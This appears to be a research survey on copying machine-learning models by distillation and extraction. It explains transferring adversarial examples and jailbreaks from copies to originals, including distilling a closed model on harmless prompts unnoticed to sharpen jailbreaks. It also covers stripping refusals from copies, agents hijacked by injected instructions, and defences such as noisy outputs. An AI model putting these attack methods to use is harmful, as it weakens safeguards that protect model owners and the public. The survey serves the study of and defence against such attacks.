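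Papernot and colleagues presented the first practical version of this attack at a conference in 2017, and their results suggest that the copy need not be very accurate. MetaMind's digit classifier was 94.97% accurate and their best-known copy was only 81.2% accurate, yet the original misclassified 84.24% of the images altered to fool that copy. They started a second copy from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. It was 67.0% accurate, and 78.72% of its adversarial examples fooled the original. However, the changes to the images were large, up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is nearly ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

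Adversarial examples made on a copy generally work better against the original when the copy is closer to it. In *ActiveThief*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) queried classifiers with unlabelled public data, choosing the items most informative for the current copy. Adversarial examples from their copies fooled the original classifiers more often than those from copies made with Papernot and colleagues' method. Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of small networks almost exactly, and every adversarial example they computed on these copies also fooled the originals.

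### Why adversarial examples transfer

Papernot and colleagues attribute transfer to the similar decision boundaries of the two models, whose gradients they found to be correlated. A short calculation shows why the gradients matter. Suppose the attacker may move an image x a Euclidean distance r and follows the gradient of the copy's loss. If r is small, the original's loss L_O rises by about

$$L_O(x+\delta) - L_O(x) \approx r\,\|\nabla L_O(x)\|\cos\theta$$

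where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. With white-box access to the original, θ is zero and the rise is as large as possible. A copy whose gradient is at right angles to the original's is no use at all. The other factor, the size of the original's gradient, measures how sensitive the original is to small changes. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found both factors at work. In its tests on handwritten digits, the better aligned two models' gradients were, the more similar the adversarial changes computed on them.

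In the two-feature example, the original outputs sign(x₁) and the fragile copy outputs sign(x₁ + 20·x₂). Suppose the attacker can move the input (1, 0.1) a distance of 1.05, which is just enough to make x₁ negative and fool the original. The fragile copy's gradient points almost entirely along x₂, so following it lowers x₁ only to about 0.95, and the original still answers correctly. A robust copy that outputs sign(x₁ + 0.1·x₂) has nearly the same gradient as the original, so following it lowers x₁ to about −0.04, which fools the original.

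Something similar probably happens with photographs. Ordinary models rely on many of the same easily reversed features, so a change that reverses them for one model often reverses them for another. A robust original relies on these features much less, so an attack computed on an ordinary copy wastes most of its allowed change on them.

### Attacking a robust original

Yuan and colleagues tested this on an original model trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training. They computed adversarial examples on several models with 20-step PGD and sent them to the original. One of these models was a copy made with DFHL-RS, their attack for copying robustness without real images. DFMS-HL and DFME are earlier data-free attacks designed only for accuracy. The table shows how often the examples fooled the original at three limits on the change to each pixel.

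| Model used to compute the attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original itself (white-box) | 13.5% | 31.3% | 49.0% |
| DFHL-RS copy | 10.5% | 24.6% | 39.3% |
| Robust model trained on the real data | 10.3% | 24.3% | 40.4% |
| Ordinary copy (DFMS-HL) | 6.1% | 14.5% | 23.9% |
| Ordinary copy (DFME) | 3.7% | 9.1% | 15.8% |

The white-box rate at 8/255 matches the fall in the original's accuracy, from 82.6% to 51.3%, so the rates appear to measure the share of images that the original classified correctly before the attack but not after it. If so, attacks made with the DFHL-RS copy reduced the original's accuracy to about 58%, and attacks made with the better of the two ordinary copies reduced it to about 68%.

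Yuan and colleagues note that the gap in success rate between their copy and white-box access narrows as the permitted change gets smaller. This is true in percentage points, but the copy consistently achieved 78% to 80% of the white-box success rate, compared with 27% to 49% for the ordinary copies. Robustness may not explain all of this difference, because DFME normally uses about half as many queries as DFHL-RS.

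The robust model trained on the real data did as well as the DFHL-RS copy and required no queries to the original. Here too, copying is useful mainly to an attacker who has no suitable images.

Larger experiments show the same pattern, though they used public models rather than copies. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine transfer attacks across 181 image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, attacks computed on ordinary models raised the error rate by an average of 71.4 percentage points on other ordinary models but only 2.5 on robust models. Attacks computed on robust models raised the error rate of other robust models by 7.2 to 9.0 points. The most effective attack raised the error rate of robust models by 3.4 points when computed on an ordinary model and by 17.2 when computed on a robust one.

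Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found in *RobustBlack* that one of the strongest transfer attacks on ImageNet succeeded 87% of the time against an ordinary model but about 2% of the time against an adversarially trained one. Computing attacks on robust models raised success rates against robust targets by about six points on average, but lowered them by 35 points against an ordinary target. The attacker therefore needs a copy that matches the original in robustness, and using a robust copy of an ordinary model would usually weaken the attack.

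It is less clear how robust the copy must be. Fenaux and colleagues tested ten robust CIFAR-10 models, from the weakest to the strongest, and found no consistent relationship between a model's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transferred. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result suggests that a copy can be useful even if it keeps only part of the original's robustness.

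Attackers do better with a matching model, so an owner might try to hide whether the original is robust. Fenaux and colleagues analysed this choice as a game and found that disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 percentage points. This benefit assumes an attacker who cannot query the original, since a customer could find out whether it is robust by sending it altered images.

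### Defences that depend on secret weights

By definition, no attack within the permitted limit can push accuracy below the original's robust accuracy, whichever model the attacker uses. Keeping the weights secret therefore preserves at most the gap between this floor and the accuracy under attacks that don't need the weights. Yuan and colleagues' original had 51.3% accuracy under PGD. If that is taken as the floor, secrecy preserved about 17 percentage points of accuracy against attacks made with the better ordinary copy and about 7 against those made with the DFHL-RS copy.

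Secrecy protects a model far more when the model has no robustness of its own. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to resist adversarial examples computed on a few public models. The table compares their CIFAR-10 model with the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture. Transfer accuracy is accuracy under the most successful of 264 attacks from 24 public models. The last column gives accuracy under Square, an attack that needs no copy and adjusts the image after each of up to 1,000 queries.

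| Model | Clean accuracy | Transfer accuracy | Accuracy under Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 8.8% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 67.3% |

PubDef looks better on the first two measures, but PGD with access to its weights reduced its accuracy to 0%. Its 88.6% accuracy under attack therefore depends entirely on the attacker having nothing better than public models. Sitawarin and colleagues state this assumption and rely on other defenses, such as query limits, to enforce it. Adding random noise to counter the Square attack raised PubDef's accuracy under that attack to between 75.6% and 79.8%, but lowered its clean accuracy.

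They also acknowledge that an attacker might bypass the defence by training a private model on PubDef's own labels, but they did not test this. PubDef was trained against only four public models and resisted attacks from the other 20 almost as well, so it might also resist attacks from a copy that resembles those models. The danger is a copy close enough to share PubDef's particular weaknesses. As copies improve, PubDef could lose nearly all its protection, whereas a model with 50% robust accuracy would keep at least that 50%.

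Attacks computed on a copy sometimes show that the original model is less robust than it seemed. Papernot and colleagues adversarially trained a digit classifier on changes of up to 0.15 and attacked it with changes of 0.3. The classifier misclassified 10.1% of images altered using its own gradients but 38.5% of those altered using a copy's gradients. This gap is a sign of the gradient masking described earlier. Defensive distillation likewise blocked an attack computed on the distilled model itself but not one computed on an undistilled copy.

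When Papernot and colleagues trained the classifier on changes of up to 0.3, the direct attack succeeded on only 0.9% of images and the attack through the copy on 1.3%. Both attacks used a single gradient step, so a stronger attack might have done better. Still, the copy helped the attacker very little once the original could resist changes of the size the attacker used.

Djilani and colleagues found that models with better white-box robustness also tended to be better at resisting attacks made without access to their weights, although the improvement levelled off among the best models. One exception combined a robust network with an ordinary one. It ranked second against white-box attacks but did worse than some much weaker models against several transfer attacks, probably because those attacks exploited the ordinary network.

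An owner who tests a model only with attacks built on a single copy may therefore get a misleading result. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 3,540 pairings of 60 detectors. Attacks transferred better between detectors with the same underlying network or training data, but which similarity mattered most depended on the attack. Attacks from one source model could have a low success rate against a detector, or attacks from many could have a low average, even though the detector was vulnerable to attacks from another source.

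### Attacks on language models

For language models, the corresponding attack is to tune a jailbreak on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) showed that this could work against commercial models of the time, though much less well against Claude 2 than the others.

Later results were less consistent. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested such attacks on 13 open models and found that they did not transfer reliably. Models whose safety training used preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers, were very hard to jailbreak even when the researchers tuned the attack directly on them. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also reports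 unreliable transfer to proprietary models. Its explanation is that the added text draws the original model's attention away from the harmful words in a request, but much of the target model's attention returns to them.

Distilling the target first seems to make transfer more likely. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, began by measuring how similarly 20 open models represent 10,000 harmless prompts. For each model, they linked every prompt to the 100 prompts with the closest internal representations. If G and G′ are the sets of links for two models, their similarity is

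$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

They then tested the models on 10,329 jailbreak prompts. Among pairs of highly similar models, a jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of whether it would work on the other. Among less similar pairs, how well it predicted this varied widely, which fits the inconsistent transfer that Meade and colleagues found.

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained three student models on three teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added refusals that each student had written, so that it would keep its safeguards. The teachers never received a harmful request, so an owner watching for such requests would have noticed nothing. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42.

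After distillation, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher for all three pairs. Part of this evidence comes from a fixed set of prompts. Since neither those prompts nor the teacher changed, the gain there means a known jailbreak's strength on the student had become a better predictor of whether it would work on the teacher. In a separate test, the researchers tuned new attacks on each student before and after distillation, and the attacks tuned afterwards transferred better.

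This is good evidence that harmless answers can carry information about a model's weaknesses, but it does not show how well the method would work against a commercial service. All the teachers were open models, and each jailbreak's score was the highest from ten of the teacher's answers, so a single attempt would succeed less often. Comparison with a student trained on another model's answers would also have helped separate the effect of imitating the teacher from that of further training. When student and teacher came from the same family, distillation barely changed their similarity, perhaps because they were already closely related.

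Owners may be able to use transfer for defense. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) studies whether jailbreaks written for large models also work on much smaller ones. If they do, an owner could screen a prompt on a small model before the large one answers it.

Angell and colleagues conclude that refusal training alone cannot stop attacks developed through distillation, and they recommend separate classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs. A student trained only on harmless answers does not learn to imitate such a classifier, so an attacker cannot use the student to test attacks against it offline. To learn what the classifier blocks, the attacker would have to send suspicious prompts to the service itself, where the owner can see them.

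## Whether refusals and safeguards carry over to copies of language models

A student model trained only on the teacher's answers to harmless questions has no examples of refusals to learn from. It may learn to find flaws in software without learning to refuse to help people who want to exploit them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that illicitly distilled models probably won't keep the original's safeguards, but it reports no test of this.

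A copy doesn't include the original model's filters, monitoring or account rules, but it can inherit refusals trained into the original's weights. How well these refusals carry over depends on which answers the copier collects and what other training the copy gets.

### Where a copy's refusals come from

A copier who sends prompts x from some distribution q to an original O, and trains a copy Ô on the answers y, minimises

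$$L(\hat O) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim O(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log \hat O(y\mid x)\big]$$

Only prompts from q affect this loss. If these prompts are all programming exercises, the loss is the same whether the copy would refuse a request for malware or fulfil it. The copy's response to such a request then depends on how the training generalises and on how the copy behaved before that training.

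A few refusals will probably get into the copy's training data. If the original refuses one prompt in 10,000, a copier who collects 16 million answers gets 1,600 refusals. But refusals tend to use the same few phrases, so a text search will find most of them. Even a copier with no interest in misuse may delete them, because customers dislike a model that refuses needlessly.

The copier's starting model may already refuse harmful requests, but copying can make it refuse less often. Fine-tuning on long reasoning answers can improve a model's reasoning but make it less safe. Angell and colleagues mixed refusals into their student models' training data to prevent this. The copier can also add safety training afterwards, so a copy may rarely refuse because the copier skipped this step, whatever its training answers contained.

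Some copiers train their model on the original's scores instead of its answers. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had Claude grade answers against rubrics so that its scores could guide the training of another model. A copy trained this way learns to refuse only if the copier includes harmful requests and the original gives refusals high scores.

Anthropic also says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those topics. If so, DeepSeek used Claude to add restrictions that Claude does not have.

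### Harmless questions, harmful skills

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, points out that a student model trained on many harmless answers about coding and defensive security may learn skills that also serve attackers. For example, both a programmer fixing a security flaw and a criminal exploiting it have to find it first. The original model's refusals and filters do little to keep the student from learning such skills, because none of the copier's questions is harmful.

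OpenAI described an internal study of how such skills transfer. The company hides its models' reasoning from users and shows them only a summary. Every training run started from the same pretrained student and used a teacher's work on programming and defensive security tasks. One version of the student learned from what users normally see: the teacher's final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use. The other had access to the teacher's exact reasoning.

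After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained with the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks than the student trained on visible answers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. The researchers then trained both students with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a high score. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report, says the student trained with the exact reasoning then stayed ahead only at the largest amount of computation tested, while the other student did better with less.

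OpenAI takes the results as a sign that hiding a model's reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The second stage weakens that conclusion, because a well-funded copier would also use reinforcement learning. The study was designed to measure what exact reasoning adds to visible answers. To find out how much a student learns from the visible answers themselves, the researchers would have to compare it with the same student trained without a teacher. Benchmark scores also measure a model's abilities and don't show what it will refuse to do.

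### A restriction that did not carry over

In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) of the AI company CTGT tested whether a teacher model's restrictions pass to students trained on its answers about another subject. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that censors its answers on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. To measure this censorship, they paired 76 sensitive questions with similar questions on neutral subjects and had four judges score the answers. The teacher's answers were 45 points more censored on the sensitive questions than on the neutral ones.

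Yu and colleagues then trained American models on the teacher's answers to financial questions. The students got better at financial reasoning but were no more censored on the sensitive questions than the models they started from. Political censorship is different from refusing to help with a cyberattack, but a student would have to learn both in the same way, and financial answers contain few examples of either.

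The experiment is weaker evidence about copies that depend heavily on their teacher. A model trained on its own answers reached the same financial score as one trained on DeepSeek's, so much of the improvement may have come from the training procedure. A student that learned little from its teacher would be very unlikely to inherit the teacher's restrictions. CTGT released a finance model with the study, so it had a commercial interest in showing that students of Chinese models are safe to use.

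### What can pass through harmless answers

A model's tone shows in all its answers, so a copy can pick it up without seeing any refusals. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. The copies imitated ChatGPT's style well and picked up its low toxicity, but they gained little of its ability on tasks that the training answers did not cover. AI companies fear nearly the opposite, a copy with the original's abilities but without its protections. However, low toxicity mostly means that a model avoids insults and slurs, and a polite model can still explain how to break into a bank's network.

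A student model can also pick up a teacher's traits through subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then removed any reference to the trait from the sequences, but a student trained on them still acquired it. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

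A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose both models start from the same weights θ₀, and the teacher has since moved a small distance to θ₀ + Δ_T. Let J(x) be the derivatives of the model's outputs on x with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J(x)Δ_T. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

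$$\Delta_S = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\big]\,\Delta_T$$

and the overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\|J(x)\,\Delta_T\|^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

The student therefore never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever the inputs x are about, and it may acquire part of the trait. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because the same change to the weights would then have a different effect in each model. The calculation covers only one small step, so it can't be used to estimate how much of a trait passes to the student in a full training run.

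*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) sets out a way to measure this effect for refusals. The researchers took chat models from the Llama and Qwen families as teachers and suppressed their tendency to refuse by adjusting their internal activations with a strength α. They then collected the teachers' answers to harmless prompts, trained students on them, and tried 100 jailbreak prompts on every model. If ASR is the attack success rate, the share of those prompts that gets an unsafe answer, the transfer ratio is

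$$\tau(\alpha) = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{student}}(\alpha) - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{student}}(\text{control})}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{teacher}}(\alpha) - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{teacher}}(0)}$$

The control student learns from an unaltered teacher. Suppose the adjustment raises the teacher's attack success rate from 5% to 45%, and the student's rate ends up 10 points above the control's. The ratio is then 10/40, or 0.25, so a quarter of the teacher's increase carried over to the student. The control is needed because fine-tuning on harmless answers can weaken refusals even when the teacher is safe.

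Subliminal learning probably matters little when a Chinese company copies Claude or GPT, because the original and the copy start from different base models. The same is probably true of Yu and colleagues' experiment, which paired a Chinese teacher with American students. Subliminal learning could matter more when somebody adapts an open-weight model and sells access to it. If a thief copies that service into the same open-weight model, the two share a base model, and the copy could pick up some of the service's refusals or weaknesses from answers about unrelated topics.

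### Training a copy to refuse

Someone copying a model can try to copy its refusals too, by sending it harmful prompts and training the copy on its responses. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tried this approach on three smaller models and found that it made them less safe. The researchers sent about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini, trained the smaller models on its refusals, and then tested them on 3,150 other prompts.

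These students were already chat models with their own safety training, so the new training may have disrupted refusals that worked. Whether or not it did, the result gives reason to doubt that refusals carry over by themselves, because these students trained almost entirely on refusals and a thief's training data would contain only a few.

One possible reason is that the student learns little more than how a refusal starts. A language model writes one token at a time, and once it has written an apology, the rest of the refusal follows easily. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) argues that training on standard refusals does not necessarily teach a model to refuse, because models trained this way still comply if an attacker supplies the first words of a helpful answer.

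Akhondzadeh and colleagues propose using one model as both teacher and student. The student receives a harmful request disguised by an attacker, while the teacher receives the plain request and can recognise it as harmful. Through on-policy distillation, the student learns what the teacher would have written at each point in the student's own answers, even after the student has begun to comply. The resulting models resisted attacks better than the best existing defences and lost little accuracy on multiple-choice tests. They could also switch to refusing partway through an answer.

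An attacker usually lacks the access that on-policy distillation requires and has only complete refusals, in which the original model refused from the first word. A copy trained on these would probably refuse openly harmful requests more reliably than disguised ones.

*SafeSteer* (2026) shows that distillation can transfer safe behaviour selectively when the trainer intends it to. The researchers, who controlled both the teacher and the students, adjusted the teacher model to refuse almost everything and then distilled its safety into four different models. The teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the students did not refuse them excessively.

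A model that refuses every request would score perfectly on a test made up only of harmful ones. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a study of distillation methods, therefore also tracks safety accuracy, the share of all prompts on which the student correctly refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one. A model that refused everything would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

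The same study shows that the instructions around a request can strongly affect how often a model refuses it. With one prompt template, a teacher from Google's Gemma 3 family refused 32% of harmless requests and its student refused 10%. With another, the teacher refused 12% and the student 19.5%, before any distillation. Someone comparing an original with a suspected copy could therefore find either model more cautious, depending on the template. A fair comparison would use the same instructions for both models and repeat the test with several versions of those instructions.

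### Government tests of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The center also tried to divert agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, with malicious instructions. Agents based on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on the American models.

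US agencies have since said that DeepSeek trained its R1 model partly on the answers of American models. If that is right, these figures could reflect a loss of safeguards, but weak safety training could produce the same figures in a model that had learned nothing from American ones. DeepSeek decided how much safety training R1 received, and no version of R1 without the disputed data is available for comparison. Only DeepSeek could settle this, by training the model with and without that data and then giving both versions the same safety training.

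### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Soon after R1 appeared in January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying one of its models. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*.

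In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of large-scale campaigns to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a more detailed advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies named six Chinese companies and said they had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

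The table combines the two accounts. The details about Z.AI come from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What Anthropic says it sought | What the agencies say it improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | R1 and V3 |
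| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision | Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use | M2 |
| Alibaba | not in the February account | | Qwen models |
| StepFun | not in the February account | | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | not in the February account | | Chain-of-thought reasoning |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Almost everything in the third column is useful commercial work, which fits the expectation that a copier's training data will contain few refusals. The column also includes a lot of programming, the kind of harmless answer that OpenAI worries about.

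The dates in the advisory's passage on DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek collected the data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the sources they list include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Even the oldest Claude model on the list came out after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the collection period would still be wrong.

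OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September, describes an attempt in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests over two days. OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the effort, but that it was not sure all the users belonged to a single group and that the requests did not necessarily succeed. The company has since tightened its protections.

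That month, Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's own customers to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. Answers collected this way might contain more refusals than answers to prompts that a copier writes, since some customers will have asked for things Claude declines to do.

### Denials and countercharges

China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory's claims groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. It described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, according to an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, but had denied in July that Kimi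 K3 was produced by distillation. That same month, Beijing accused American developers of training on the output of Chinese models, according to CNA's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*.

Some evidence supports that countercharge. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, written by a developer of the Olmo models at the American institute Ai2, states that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Olmo also learned from a mixture of open and closed models. Elon Musk's xAI distilled from OpenAI's models, as emerged during the court case between Musk and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling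 model.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas Anthropic describes fraudulent accounts and users in a country where it doesn't sell Claude. Even so, Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that what the American companies had reported was a contractual violation, a breach of their terms of service. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) and calls distillation a cost-effective way to transfer skills between models. The advisory makes this distinction a little less clear, because one of the models it says Moonshot distilled is gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights.

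Both sides have money at stake. Many companies prefer Chinese models because they cost less, and dozens of startups wrote to the Trump administration in July to oppose a ban or strict limits on them. Restrictions on distillation would help OpenAI and Anthropic keep those customers. Anthropic also used its February account to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended distillation as part of how open-source AI works and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage.

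The warnings about safeguards may still be true, but people use the word for different things. Kratsios said in April that distillation can strip away guardrails, and according to Axios he meant the ones that keep a model's answers ideologically neutral and truthful. Those have little to do with refusing to help build a weapon. Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction* reports the agencies' concern that better Chinese models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities. That would be a danger even if every copy kept the original's refusals, because a government that owns a model can train it to stop refusing.

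Outsiders also find it hard to establish that one model learned from another. Researchers from the University of Tübingen and several other institutions gave open-weight models 90 questions and the first few words of the reasoning that a closed model had written for each. On some prompts, Kimi K3's continuations were strikingly similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Those of Inkling and a DeepSeek model did not resemble the Claude model's in this way. According to The Indian Express, the researchers nevertheless wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

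Similar reasoning could have other causes. Text written by Claude and GPT is common on the internet, so a company that trains on web pages will pick some of it up without querying either model. Developers can also buy logs of other people's conversations with a model. The accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI traced are stronger evidence that somebody collected answers on purpose. However, the companies hold most of that evidence, and nobody can tell from it how much the answers contributed to the finished model.

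Proving that Kimi K3 learned from Claude would not show whether it lost any safeguards in the process. A company that distilled heavily could add thorough safety training before release, while a model trained entirely on its developer's own data could refuse nothing.

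## Making models harder to copy

Owners try to prevent copying in four main ways. They alter the model's answers, watch for suspicious queries, require more resources for each query, or change the answers so that a model trained on them learns little. Most of these defences aim to protect a model's accuracy or reasoning ability, so they may or may not stop someone from copying its robustness.

Li and colleagues considered several defenses against BEST, their attack for copying a model's robustness. Altering the model's output probabilities doesn't affect BEST, which needs only hard labels. They also found that an attacker could defeat detection, but that proof of work, which makes customers do computation for each answer, remained a serious obstacle.

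### Altered probabilities

The mildest change is to round the probabilities the model returns. Rounding mainly hinders attackers who recover a network's weights by measuring how its output responds to tiny changes in the input, since a tiny change usually leaves an answer rounded to two decimal places the same. Weight recovery copies robustness along with everything else, so blocking it is useful, and honest users lose almost nothing. But rounding barely affects someone who trains a new model on the answers, because training on a probability of 0.70 has nearly the same effect as training on 0.6983.

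Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, describe a stronger defence called Prediction Poisoning. It changes the probabilities, within a limit, so that the gradient a copier computes from them points as far as possible from the correct direction. Suppose a digit classifier gives an image 70% for "7" and 20% for "1". The service might return 50% for "7" and 40% for "4". This doesn't affect honest users who only need the top class, but those who use the probabilities to decide which images a person should check can no longer trust them.

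A copier can get round this defence by discarding the probabilities and keeping only the predicted label, "7". BEST and the data-free attack DFHL-RS both do this, so withholding the probabilities entirely would not stop them either. In Li and colleagues' ordinary attack, the copy trained on hard labels was slightly more robust than the one trained on soft labels.

To affect these attacks, the noise has to change the top class. An owner can limit the damage by adding noise only near the decision boundary. With two classes, the service could return the true label in that zone with probability

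$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and the wrong one otherwise. At ε = 1, 27% of the labels in the zone are wrong. This should hinder BEST more than ordinary copying, because BEST looks for images near the boundary. However, an attacker who can send the same image 25 times and take the majority answer gets the true label about 99% of the time. The owner can prevent this by always giving the same answer to the same image, but the attacker can then send 25 slightly different images.

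Noise near the boundary also makes the original model less robust. Normally an attacker has to push a photograph across the boundary to change its label. With this defence, the attacker only has to push it into the noisy zone, where more than a quarter of the answers are wrong.

### Noise that does not average out

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) analysed which kinds of noise work best, using a statistical framework they call Model Privacy. The owner has a function f* and answers each query X_i with f*(X_i) + e_i, where e_i is the noise. The attacker fits a copy f̂ₙ to n such answers. The framework defines two quantities, the utility loss u and the privacy level PL:

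$$u_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f^*(X_i),\, f^*(X_i)+e_i\big)\Big]$$

$$\mathrm{PL}_n = \inf_{\text{attacks}}\ \sup_{f^*}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f^*, \hat f_n)\big]$$

Here ℓ measures error. Utility loss is the average error in the answers that honest users receive. The privacy level is the error that remains in the copy when the attacker uses the best available attack on the model that is hardest to copy. Wang and colleagues compare defences only at the same utility loss, because otherwise a service that returned pure noise would rank best.

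Independent noise does badly because an attacker can average it away. Suppose k answers to nearby queries each carry noise of variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The noise in their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big[\frac{1}{k}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)\rho\Big]$$

If the noise is independent, ρ is zero and the variance falls towards zero as k grows. If ρ is 0.1, the variance never falls below 0.1σ², however many queries the attacker sends.

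The table applies Wang and colleagues' results to a function of one variable with a bounded slope, 10,000 queries and a utility loss of U = 0.01. The values ignore constant factors. In the third row, the correlation between two answers j places apart falls slowly, as j^(−0.2). The result for constant noise assumes that the attacker predicts each value by averaging the answers to the nearest queries.

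| Noise | Copy's error | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| None | at most n⁻² | 0.00000001 |
| Independent | (U/n)^(2/3) | 0.0001 |
| Slowly fading correlation | (U/n)^(2/3) + U·n^(−0.2) | 0.0017 |
| The same shift for every answer | U | 0.01 |

An attacker who knows the correct answers to a few queries can estimate a constant shift and subtract it, although such a shift looks like the best defence. Correlated noise works best when the owner receives all the queries at once and can give similar inputs similar noise. Most online services, however, answer immediately. Wang and colleagues note that when an attacker sends such a service one query at a time, the owner can only correlate the noise in order of arrival, which may let the attacker learn faster.

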